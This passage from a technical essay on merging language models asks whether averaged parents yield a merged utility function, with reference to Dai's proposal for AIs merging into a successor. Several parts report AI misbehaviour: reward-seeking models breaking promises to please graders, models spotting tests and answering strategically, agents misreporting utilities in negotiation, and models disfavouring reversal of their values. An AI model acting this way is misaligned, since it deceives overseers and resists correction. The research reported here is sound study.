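The prediction from the receiving network is good enough to use for small steps. It identified 82% of the images whose classification changed, and 79% of the images it flagged did change. For full merges of all six networks, the cosine fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging method. Taking the derivative at two points along the path raised the cosine to at least 0.96.

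Hidekel and Raviv then tried to improve the mixing coefficients of a finished merge by using the derivatives. Average accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.6% when they took the derivatives at the merged network, and fell to 83.7% when they took them at the pretrained model.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In small trials with three models, the cosine ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 at the receiving network. At the pretrained model it ranged from 0.11 to 0.68, so that starting point was sometimes fairly informative. For one of these models, the derivative predicted fairly well which texts would become less probable (a rank correlation of 0.77) but could not predict which of the model's own answers would get worse (0.02), and those answers would matter most to anyone merging reward-trained language models.

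### Similar task vectors and merge collapse

The angle between task vectors can be computed without inputs or test runs, but it can't reliably predict how much merging will damage a parent. In the two-parameter example, the task vectors (0, 2) and (0.5, 0) are at right angles, yet adding the second raises the first parent's output by half. The angle counts every parameter equally, while the damage depends on how sensitive the first parent's outputs are to each one. In Hamidieh and colleagues' reinforcement learning example, the parents' parameter changes were nearly at right angles, but the changes in their output probabilities were much more similar.

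In Hidekel and Raviv's experiments, the cosine between task vectors had a correlation of only 0.12 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.75 for the derivative's prediction. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) tried several measures of conflict between parameters and found that none correlated much with merge collapse, a severe loss of ability that occurs in some merges. Collapse was much less likely when the networks' hidden states, the numerical features computed inside them, were similar.

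Another approach is to build the merge and measure how far its behaviour departs from the sum of the parents' separate changes. Four versions of the network are needed, namely the reference model, the reference model with each task vector alone, and the reference model with both. The interaction is

$$z(\text{both})-z(\text{first})-z(\text{second})+z(\text{reference}).$$

In the two-parameter example, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1, which accounts for the whole shift. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether the interaction also causes merge collapse, using merges of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models at two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Zhu calculated the interaction inside the merged network and subtracted it from the hidden states as the network ran. If the interaction caused the collapse, removing it should have restored some of the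 lost ability.

Removing the interaction restored none of the lost performance in the smaller model and at most 4% in the larger one. Later layers tend to rebuild an interaction removed early on, so Zhu also removed it continuously, at every position in the text, but the model stayed collapsed. Changing the task vectors' share of the merge did affect performance. The damage therefore came from the separate changes each task vector made. The interaction can still do harm, since doubling it in the smaller model cut the score on a coding test from 0.40 to zero.

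Zhu also examined an output measure, which divides the size of the interaction in the next-token probabilities by the size of the separate changes. Four merging methods had values within 0.015 of one another, although their behaviour scores differed by 0.6 or more. The measure also fell about twentyfold when the same prompts were put in a standard instruction template. The template made the separate changes, which are the denominator, about 13 times larger, while the interaction did not shrink. Comparing hidden states put the four methods in nearly the right order at both model sizes, which agrees with the finding about hidden states in *An Empirical Study*.

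Zhu's result may be compatible with Hidekel and Raviv's, even though it gives more weight to a task vector's effect on the reference model than to how that effect changes in a fine-tuned one. The pretrained model was also a better guide in some of Hidekel and Raviv's language models than in their image classifiers. And Zhu tried to restore lost ability only in merges that had already collapsed, where the task vectors' separate effects were large enough to do serious damage by themselves.

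All of these networks had learned different tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and one network could do both well, so lost accuracy is a fair measure of interference. When rewards score the same replies, a drop in one reward might be part of a good compromise, and only a comparison with a directly trained policy can show how much of the drop comes from interference. Many methods for reducing interference leave the parents unchanged and edit the task vectors, tune the mixing coefficients or correct the merged network. The methods below change the parents' training instead. For the merger proposal, we also have to ask whether the parents still pursue separate rewards after this training, because if they don't, part of the merger has already happened.

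### Bone Soup and parents trained on mixtures

Rame and colleagues found that adding a directly trained policy to a soup could improve the front. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, go further and train every parent on a mixture of the rewards. With two rewards, the first parent's reward is sr₁ + (1 − s)r₂ and the second's is (1 − s)r₁ + sr₂. They choose s from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after short trial runs.

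The mixing coefficient can no longer equal the preference weight, because each parent already serves both rewards. If the parties want a preference weight of w on the first reward, the coefficient of the first parent has to be

$$\lambda=\frac{w-(1-s)}{2s-1}.$$

With s = 0.7, equal preference weights still give equal coefficients. But a w of 0.7 gives λ = 1, so the "merged" model is just the first parent, which was trained directly for those preferences. A w of 1 gives coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which extrapolate beyond the parents. With s = 0.6, a w of 1 gives 3 and −2. This is a reason not to make the parents too similar, since merging then has to extrapolate far from small differences between them.

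Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two quadratic rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

With equal preference weights, the best network is (2, −0.6). The ordinary parents are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their equal average, (2, 0), falls short of the best summed reward by 0.9. Parents trained on 60–40 mixtures are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average, (2, −0.58), falls short by less than 0.001.

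Part of this improvement arises because the ordinary soup used a poorly chosen coefficient. Giving its second parent a share of 0.71 instead of 0.5 would cut its shortfall to 0.26. The rest comes from starting closer to the target, because the new parents are about a sixth as far apart as the old ones.

In the main experiments, the parents were copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the area that each method's front encloses on a plot of the two rewards, so larger is better.

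| Rewards | Rewarded soup | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general quality of summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Bone Soup also moves its final averaged model 10% to 50% further from the reference model, with the amount chosen on validation data. Some of the extra reward may come from this step instead of from the mixtures.

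The right coefficients also mattered. In a question-answering experiment with a smaller model, Xie and colleagues averaged parents trained on mixtures, with λ equal to w. The merged model was worse than a rewarded soup for factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the two other pairs of rewards.

The same experiment included direct training on the summed reward. Bone Soup's front enclosed a larger area than direct training's for all three pairs, for example 0.35 against 0.27 for factuality and relevance. But the fronts from direct training had only two or three points each, compared with nine to eleven for Bone Soup, and a front with fewer points usually encloses less area even if each point is just as good. Xie and colleagues claim, based on the plotted fronts, that Bone Soup beat direct training for two of the three pairs.

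Bone Soup trains each parent model on a mix of both rewards. With s = 0.7, each parent gives one reward a preference weight of 70% and the other 30% from the first training step. Two parties using this method would have to share their rewards, put them on a common scale and agree on a range of acceptable compromises before they trained anything. Averaging the parents then only produces compromises between the ones they were trained on.

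### VC-Soup and examples on which the rewards agree

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, leave each parent model with its own reward but change the examples it learns from. The parent models train by DPO on ranked pairs of replies. A pair from a helpfulness dataset might rank a detailed answer above a refusal, even when a harmlessness reward would prefer the refusal. Xu and colleagues argue that such pairs cause interference by pushing the parents' parameters in opposite directions, so they remove these pairs.

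They first standardise each reward. For every pair, they then calculate the gap gᵢ, which is reward i's score for the better reply minus its score for the worse one. The value consistency of the pair, with n rewards, is

$$\text{VC}=\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}.$$

A pair's consistency is the cosine between its list of reward gaps and a list of ones. A pair with gaps of 0.8 and 0.6 has a consistency of 0.99, while one with gaps of 0.8 and −0.6 has a consistency of 0.14. A threshold of about 0.7 keeps almost only pairs in which the same reply scores higher on both rewards.

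Xu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B on the pairs that passed this threshold and averaged the copies' parameters. Their results for helpfulness and harmlessness show the effect of the filter separately from the effect of the merge. The last column is the mean of the two scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness parent, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 | −0.09 |
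| Harmlessness parent, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 | −0.25 |
| Average of these parents | 1.62 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Helpfulness parent, filtered pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Harmlessness parent, filtered pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Average of the filtered parents | 2.20 | 0.57 | 1.38 |

The filtered helpfulness parent beats the ordinary merge on both rewards without any merging. Averaging also adds less after filtering. The averaged model beats every lottery between its parents on the mean score by at least 0.90 when the parents are ordinary and by at least 0.28 when they are filtered. Most of VC-Soup's advantage over an ordinary soup therefore comes from better parents.

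The filtered parents also ended up closer together, and their task vectors pointed in more similar directions. This is consistent with the filter reducing interference, but parents trained to do more similar things would be closer together anyway.

In a test that added honesty as a third reward, VC-Soup had a mean score of 2.39, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary soup and 1.42 for a model trained jointly on a weighted sum of the three DPO losses. But the joint model was trained on unfiltered pairs. Training it on the filtered pairs would have shown whether averaging has any advantage over joint training on the same data.

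Each VC-Soup parent is meant to learn a single reward, but the other rewards affect which examples it is trained on. With a threshold of zero, the filter keeps exactly the pairs for which the equally weighted sum of the standardised rewards is higher for the reply marked as better. The stricter threshold also discards nearly every case where one party would have to give way. A merger has to settle these cases, but the parents learn nothing from them about how much either party would lose. As Xu and colleagues raised the threshold, the front improved but became shorter, so the parties had fewer compromises to choose from.

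### Merging repeatedly during training

The repeated averaging tested by Ghari and colleagues limits interference by keeping the parents from getting far apart. Every m steps, all the parents restart from their average. In the experiments described earlier, this worked better than averaging once at the end.

They also prove a limit on how far the final model can fall short of the best one, assuming convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which real networks do not have. One term in the limit measures conflict, which is the gap between the loss of the best compromise and the average loss if each party could use its own ideal model. Another term grows with (m − 1)² and represents the drift between merges. For small m, the limit is tightest at m = 1, which amounts to direct training. The experiments favoured less frequent merging, so the theorem does not explain why the method worked. The direct training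 in the experiments also combined the rewards differently from the m = 1 case in the theory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of m.

A higher average reward did not always mean better balance. Ghari and colleagues divided the average reward of each output by the standard deviation of its three rewards, so a higher figure means more even rewards. Compared with averaging once, repeated averaging raised this figure from 4.59 to 4.91 for summaries but lowered it from 4.27 to 3.59 for molecules, even though the average reward for molecules went up. A party whose reward was lower than the others might prefer the model with the lower average.

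Between merges, each parent model trains only on its own reward. But after the first merge, it starts from a network that the other rewards have already shaped, so its updates depend on those rewards too. By the last merge, the parents are best understood as temporary branches of one model that has been training on all the rewards throughout.

### Training on the combination's own outputs

When parent models train separately, each learns from replies it tends to write, so its training includes few of the compromises that only their combination would write often. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, address this by drawing the training replies from the combination.

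Their method, called PRISM, combines probabilities instead of parameters. It trains one policy for each reward, π₁ to π_n, plus a policy π₋ that favours replies which fail on any of the rewards. The combination at each token is

$$\pi\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_k\pi_k^{\lambda_k}}{\pi_-^{\gamma}},\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k-\gamma=1.$$

Here γ sets how strongly the combination avoids bad replies, and is unrelated to the scaling factor in Hamidieh and colleagues' work. The combination follows the product rule of multi-objective decoding, with one extra parent that has a negative coefficient. In each round of training, the combination generates a group of replies, and each reward policy learns from its own reward's scores for those replies. The updated combination then becomes the reference policy for the next round.

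Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. PRISM reached an overall accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 52.1% for the best method that added or multiplied the rewards. When each policy was trained on its own replies instead of the combination's, accuracy fell to 52.5%. Replacing the separate reward policies with a shared one gave 52.6%. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that policies should be trained on text generated by their combination.

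The largest gains came on science questions, and most of the improvement was in formatting. A small DeepSeek model trained with PRISM put 81% of its answers to a hard set of questions in the required format, compared with 28% for the best competing method. It answered 33.0% correctly, compared with 30.8%.

The rewards are less separate than the slogan in the paper's title suggests. All the policies are the same network with a different learned prefix for each policy, and every reward's updates change the network's shared parameters. The policies also learn from joint replies, generated with coefficients that someone has to choose during training, and π₋ depends on all the rewards at once. Liang and colleagues can change the coefficients after training, and doing so shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction. But neither party could train its policy alone and then merge it with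 the other's.

### Training experts not to interfere

Ramesh and colleagues keep the parents separate. They start with networks that have already learned different tasks, which they call experts, and give each one a short extra round of training before the merge. On inputs from its own task, the expert must keep its original output probabilities. On inputs from the other tasks, it must return to the reference model's probabilities. If p_i is the original expert's distribution, p_ref the reference model's and p the adapted expert's, the training minimises

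$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own inputs}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other inputs}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p).$$

An expert that passes both tests has no effect outside its own task, so its task vector should do little harm to other tasks. The training needs example inputs from the other tasks, but not their correct answers or the other experts.

The effect is clear in the house-number network, because Ramesh and colleagues left it unchanged and adapted only the seven task vectors they added to it. Its accuracy after the addition was 94.9%, compared with 41.0% without adaptation. Nonlinear interactions could still have lowered accuracy, since each test during adaptation involved only one expert, but they reduced it little here.

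The method also helped larger language models. Ramesh and colleagues merged five experts based on Llama 3.1 8B, which specialised in following instructions, coding, mathematics, safety and answering in several languages. The experts averaged 66.5 on their own specialities. Adding their task vectors with a scaling factor gave a merged model that averaged 65.1, and adapting the experts first raised this to 66.9. For another merging method, which tunes the mixing coefficients to make predictions more confident, adaptation raised the average from 58.4 to 68.9. On following instructions, the model merged this way scored 18.1 without adaptation and 60.1 with it, compared with 60.8 for the expert.

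The adaptation for these results used the test set questions without their answers. In a check on image classifiers, adapting on test images raised the merged model's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.7%, while adapting on separate validation images raised it to 88.0%, so access to the test inputs explains only a small part of the gain.

Among these methods, this is the only one that keeps each parent's goal entirely separate. It works because the parents are experts in different tasks, so each can be trained not to interfere on the others' inputs. If two rewards scored replies to the same prompts, the training would pull each parent towards both its original behaviour and the reference model on the same inputs, and could at best produce an equal mixture of those two distributions.

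In the toy case with replies A, B and C, this would cut the first parent's probability for A from 81% to 57%, and likewise the second parent's probability for B. The logarithmic pool of the adapted parents would give the compromise C a probability of 29%, down from 58% before the adaptation and below the reference model's 33%.

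## Whether a merged network has a merged utility function

In Dai's proposal, the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of its founders' utility functions. The experiments so far have compared scores and output distributions, neither of which is a utility function. Finding a function that a merged network maximises would not settle whether it has a merged utility function, because every network maximises some function.

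### Every policy maximises something

As Hamidieh and colleagues point out, an imperfectly trained parent is still the ideal policy for its implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio. The same is true of any failed merge that gives every output some probability, so an averaged network that repeats one token endlessly is the ideal policy for a reward that favours repetition. In the toy case with replies A, B and C, the linear pool gave the compromise C a probability of only 18%. With β at 0.2, that pool is the ideal policy for a reward that is 0.16 higher for A and B than for C, although the summed reward is 0.2 higher for C than for either.

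Even a language model trained without rewards has an implicit reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the model's scores for possible next tokens are the optimal Q-values for some reward, assuming that its training texts came from near-optimal writers.

An implicit reward has a separate number for every output, one for each of the policy's probabilities, so it can fit any behaviour. The claim that a merged network maximises the weighted sum of rewards is therefore informative only if someone fixes the rewards and preference weights beforehand and then tests the network on new cases.

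Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on image captions in *The Missing Coefficients*. They trained 21 parents, each on a different reward, and inferred preference weights from the choices that six simulated users and one human annotator made between pairs of captions. They then merged the parents, using the inferred weights as mixing coefficients. To test whether the merged network maximised the weighted sum of the rewards, they took 42 candidates (the 21 parents, an equal average and 20 random averages), picked the one with the highest weighted sum on half of the images, and compared it with the merged network on the other half. The chosen candidate was always a single parent, and it beat the merged network in 125 of 126 comparisons.

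A single parent is also a merge, with a coefficient of 1 for itself and 0 for the others, so setting λ equal to w did not pick the best available merge. Part of the shortfall may come from how Shen and colleagues averaged the parents. Each parent's fine-tuning consisted of pairs of small matrices that the network multiplies together. They averaged the two matrices separately, which weakens the result as in Shi and colleagues' two-layer counterexample. When they averaged the products instead, the simulated users preferred the new captions, but in only 57.5% of the decided comparisons.

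The merging coefficients did carry information about what the users wanted. When they were fitted to 100 choices from each simulated user, the users preferred their own merge over an equal average in 77% of decided comparisons. A merged network can therefore shift towards the rewards its coefficients favour without maximising the weighted sum of those rewards.

### The training reward and the network's goal

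A network trained on a reward fixed in advance may learn to pursue something else. In one example, a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, which looked correct as long as running right led to the coin.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a more general substitute, in which a model learns to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced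 a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This matters for merging because two parents trained on different rewards might have the same goal. If one parent's grader rewarded helpfulness and the other's rewarded harmlessness, both parents might learn to seek the grader's approval. They would then differ in their beliefs about the grader, and averaging them would blend those beliefs. The merged network could match a policy trained directly on both rewards on every ordinary prompt, even though neither had a utility function that adds helpfulness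 to harmlessness. The effect is probably small in the merging experiments, where most parents were small models trained briefly, but Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it grows with more training. Nobody seems to have applied their method to a merged model.

### Utilities inferred from choices

Economists infer a person's utility function from choices, and the same method works on language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, with each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), chosen so that the following formula fits the choices as well as possible:

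$$P(\text{choose }a\text{ over }b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(a)+\sigma^2(b)}}\right).$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Unlike an implicit reward, this description can fail to fit a model's preferences, because it has only 1,000 parameters to cover almost 125,000 possible pairs of outcomes. It cannot fit a model that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the triples tested in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

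They warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values, and later work supports the warning. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetising a list, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker, and preferred scientific and technical work to real estate. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences. A merged model probably inherits such preferences from its parents, but an agreement to maximise a summed reward would not cover them.

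A utility function that fits a model's choices well may still have little influence on what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. In 51.2% of decided comparisons, judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly, a rate indistinguishable from chance. A plain appeal for more effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better. They may already have been trying about equally hard for every ordinary outcome, or may not have believed the claim about the sponsor. But the stated outcome could affect quality, because work done for a plainly harmful cause was worse than work done for no stated cause.

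The wording and layout of the question can also change a model's choices. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models are fairly coherent about the economic content of a choice, and their main failures come from features of the question that should not matter. Wang and colleagues had to correct for several models' strong preference for an option because of its position on the page.

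### An experiment that nobody appears to have run

No published study appears to have elicited utilities from two parent models and then from their merge. The nearest is *Personality Vector* (2025), which gave models a personality questionnaire before and after adding task vectors for particular traits. Combining five traits weakened control over each, probably because the task vectors overlapped. Questionnaire scores do not show how a model trades one outcome against another, so they cannot test whether a merged model's utility function is a weighted sum of its parents' functions.

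A direct test would need parents with different utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and two copies of one model would be even more alike. If the parents agree on 90% of pairs of outcomes, a merged network that just copies one parent will match the preferences predicted by summing the parents' utilities on at least 90% of pairs. The experimenter would therefore have to create the difference. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Training two copies of a model towards two different assemblies would give suitable parents.

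The rest of the experiment could go as follows:

1. Elicit utilities from the reference model and both parents, varying the order and wording of the options.
2. Put the parents' utilities on a common scale, choose the preference weights and publish the predicted weighted sum.
3. Merge the parents with several mixing coefficients, and train another copy directly towards the weighted sum.
4. Test all the models on new outcomes and lotteries, and count only pairs on which the parents disagree.

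The parents' utilities must be put on a common scale before adding them, because the fitted numbers grow with how consistently a model chooses. Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. both found that more capable models choose more consistently. Adding the fitted utilities with equal weights would then favour the more capable parent, even if it cared no more about the result. Setting the same two outcomes to 0 and 1 for each parent would avoid this.

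Lotteries matter because choices between guaranteed outcomes can reveal the order of a model's preferences without reliably measuring the gaps between them. Suppose one parent values outcomes A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.7, and the other values them at 0, 1 and 0.7, matching the two rewards in the toy case. Suppose also that the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in utility divided by 0.1. The table shows how often each model would choose another option over C.

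| Model | A instead of C | 90% chance of A, otherwise B | Even chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent that favours A | 95% | 88% | 12% |
| Parent that favours B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Parents taking turns at random | 48% | 44% | 12% |
| Equally weighted sum | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A model with the summed utility function values every lottery between A and B at 0.5, so it should turn down C equally often whatever the odds. Parents that take turns choosing behave differently from this model when the odds are uneven, but are indistinguishable from it when A and B are equally likely.

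Multi-objective decoding would pass this test automatically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that a model answering with a single token follows exactly the rule assumed in the table, with its scores for the answers serving as utilities. The product rule averages the parents' log-odds, which gives the bottom row. If each parent values lotteries as expected utility theory requires, their pool does too. This is a milder form of the triviality problem, since the parents' fitted utilities and the rule for combining them already determine the result.

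The test is informative for averaged parameters, where no such arithmetic applies. For decoding, it is informative only in cases that take more than one token, such as when the model carries out a task it has chosen. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason to include such tasks for both methods, because a merged model might choose tasks according to the weighted sum but work on them as though it had no such preferences.

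### Merging networks and merging agents

The best argument for treating these experiments as evidence about Dai's merger is that some of the difficulties are mathematical, so they arise no matter who is merging. A weighted sum never selects an option inside a dent in the Pareto front, and changing the units of one utility function changes the bargain. The experiments also show what goes wrong when a combination only approximates the sum, and agents would face the same problems if they built their successor by combining networks.

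Averaging two networks' weights requires that both were trained from a common starting point. Agents descended from one model would meet this requirement. Agents from rival developers would not, but they could still combine their outputs or train a new network on the sum of their utility functions, so the requirement is a less serious limitation than it may seem.

The analogy is weakest where the parties have interests of their own. In every merging experiment, the experimenter sets the coefficients and reads the parents' outputs. Unlike the rewards used to train parent models, an agent in a negotiation could misreport its utilities to get a better outcome. Suppose the two parents in the table were agents reporting their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent favouring A had a weight of 0.51. If both are honest, the successor chooses C. If the agent favouring A claims that C is worth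 only 0.2 to it, the successor chooses A, and that agent's true utility rises from 0.7 to 1.

Elicitation already has a related problem. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models that recognise a question about graders as a test and answer accordingly. The researchers instilled beliefs by fine-tuning partly to avoid this. Agents bargaining over a successor would have a much stronger motive to answer strategically, so utilities fitted to their answers would be a poor basis for a contract.

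The experiments also leave out consent. Dai's AIs merge only if each expects to gain, but researchers average parent networks regardless of the effect on each one's reward. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed, larger models assigned lower utility to reversals of their strongest preferences. They do not claim that present models resist such changes. Still, a merger changes what happens to each party's values, and a party that disfavors such changes would consider that when deciding what terms to accept.

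Finally, averaging weights affects a network's abilities as well as its goals. If a merged network earns less reward than a directly trained policy, it may be aiming at a different compromise, or it may have lost some of the skill needed to reach the right one. Reward alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Having the network choose between pairs of outcomes helps, because choosing an outcome takes less skill than bringing it about. Dai's successor avoids the problem in principle, since its founders add together only their utility functions.

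### Isolating the parts that encode utility

In later online discussions, critics objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility function to add, or may encode it inside a neural network in a form nobody can write down. Dai replied that two agents could instead isolate the parts of their networks that encode utility, connect them to a new system and optimise a weighted average of the two outputs. Dai added that the agents would probably still need to look inside those parts to settle the weights.

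This proposal has little in common with averaging whole networks. The isolated parts would act as reward models, and the new system would train or plan on their weighted sum. The proposal's closest counterpart in the experiments is the directly trained policy, so the shortcomings of rewarded soups are weak evidence against it. The problems of direct training, such as dependence on units and differences between runs, are more relevant.

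Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, built something close to it on a small scale. Like Son and colleagues, they trained a separate value model for each reward, but theirs score every possible next token at once. At each step, the system picks the token with the highest value of

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid h_t)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda_V\,V(h_t,y_t)\big),$$

where V is the weighted sum of the value models' scores, h_t is the text so far and λ_V sets the strength of the guidance. They also tried replacing the separate value models with one whose parameters were the average of theirs.

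For helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging the value models' parameters and adding their outputs gave nearly identical fronts. Adding outputs was slightly better for helpfulness and humour, while one kind of averaged value model was better for summaries. So two agents that have isolated their utilities might still be able to average the parameters instead of running both parts. This worked for value models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 model. Adding outputs requires only two numbers on a common scale, so it would suit agents with unrelated networks.

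The harder question is whether an agent has a separate part that encodes its utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear readouts to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the readouts were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This is encouraging because a readout can supply the number needed for the weighted average. But the readout depends on the rest of the network to represent the outcome it scores, so the part that an agent hands over might have to include most of its network.

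Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a more compact signal of value: less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. When they switched off these neurons in one layer at a time, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Value here means the chance of a correct answer, not how much the model wants an outcome. The researchers caution that the neurons may matter for other reasons, such as unusually large activity. The result is therefore only a hint that valuing and thinking rely on some of the same parts of the model.

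Copying part of a network is easier than removing it, and the merger needs only a copy. But the copy would have to stay accurate while a capable successor searched for outcomes that score highly on it. Ichihara and colleagues' readability formula gave a nearly perfect score to a "Japanese translation" that was written in English. A readout fitted to a few hundred familiar outcomes could fail in the same way on outcomes that neither founder had considered.

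Dai suggested that agents whose utilities are too entangled to isolate might be outcompeted by agents that are nearly as intelligent but have cleanly separable utility functions, because those agents could merge and coordinate better. The argument depends on how much ability an agent gives up for separability, which no experiment described here measures. Dai also thought that agents without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. They would have to define the compromise some other way, such as by agreeing on a large set of choices that the successor should make, and they could check the result by offering it choices outside that set.
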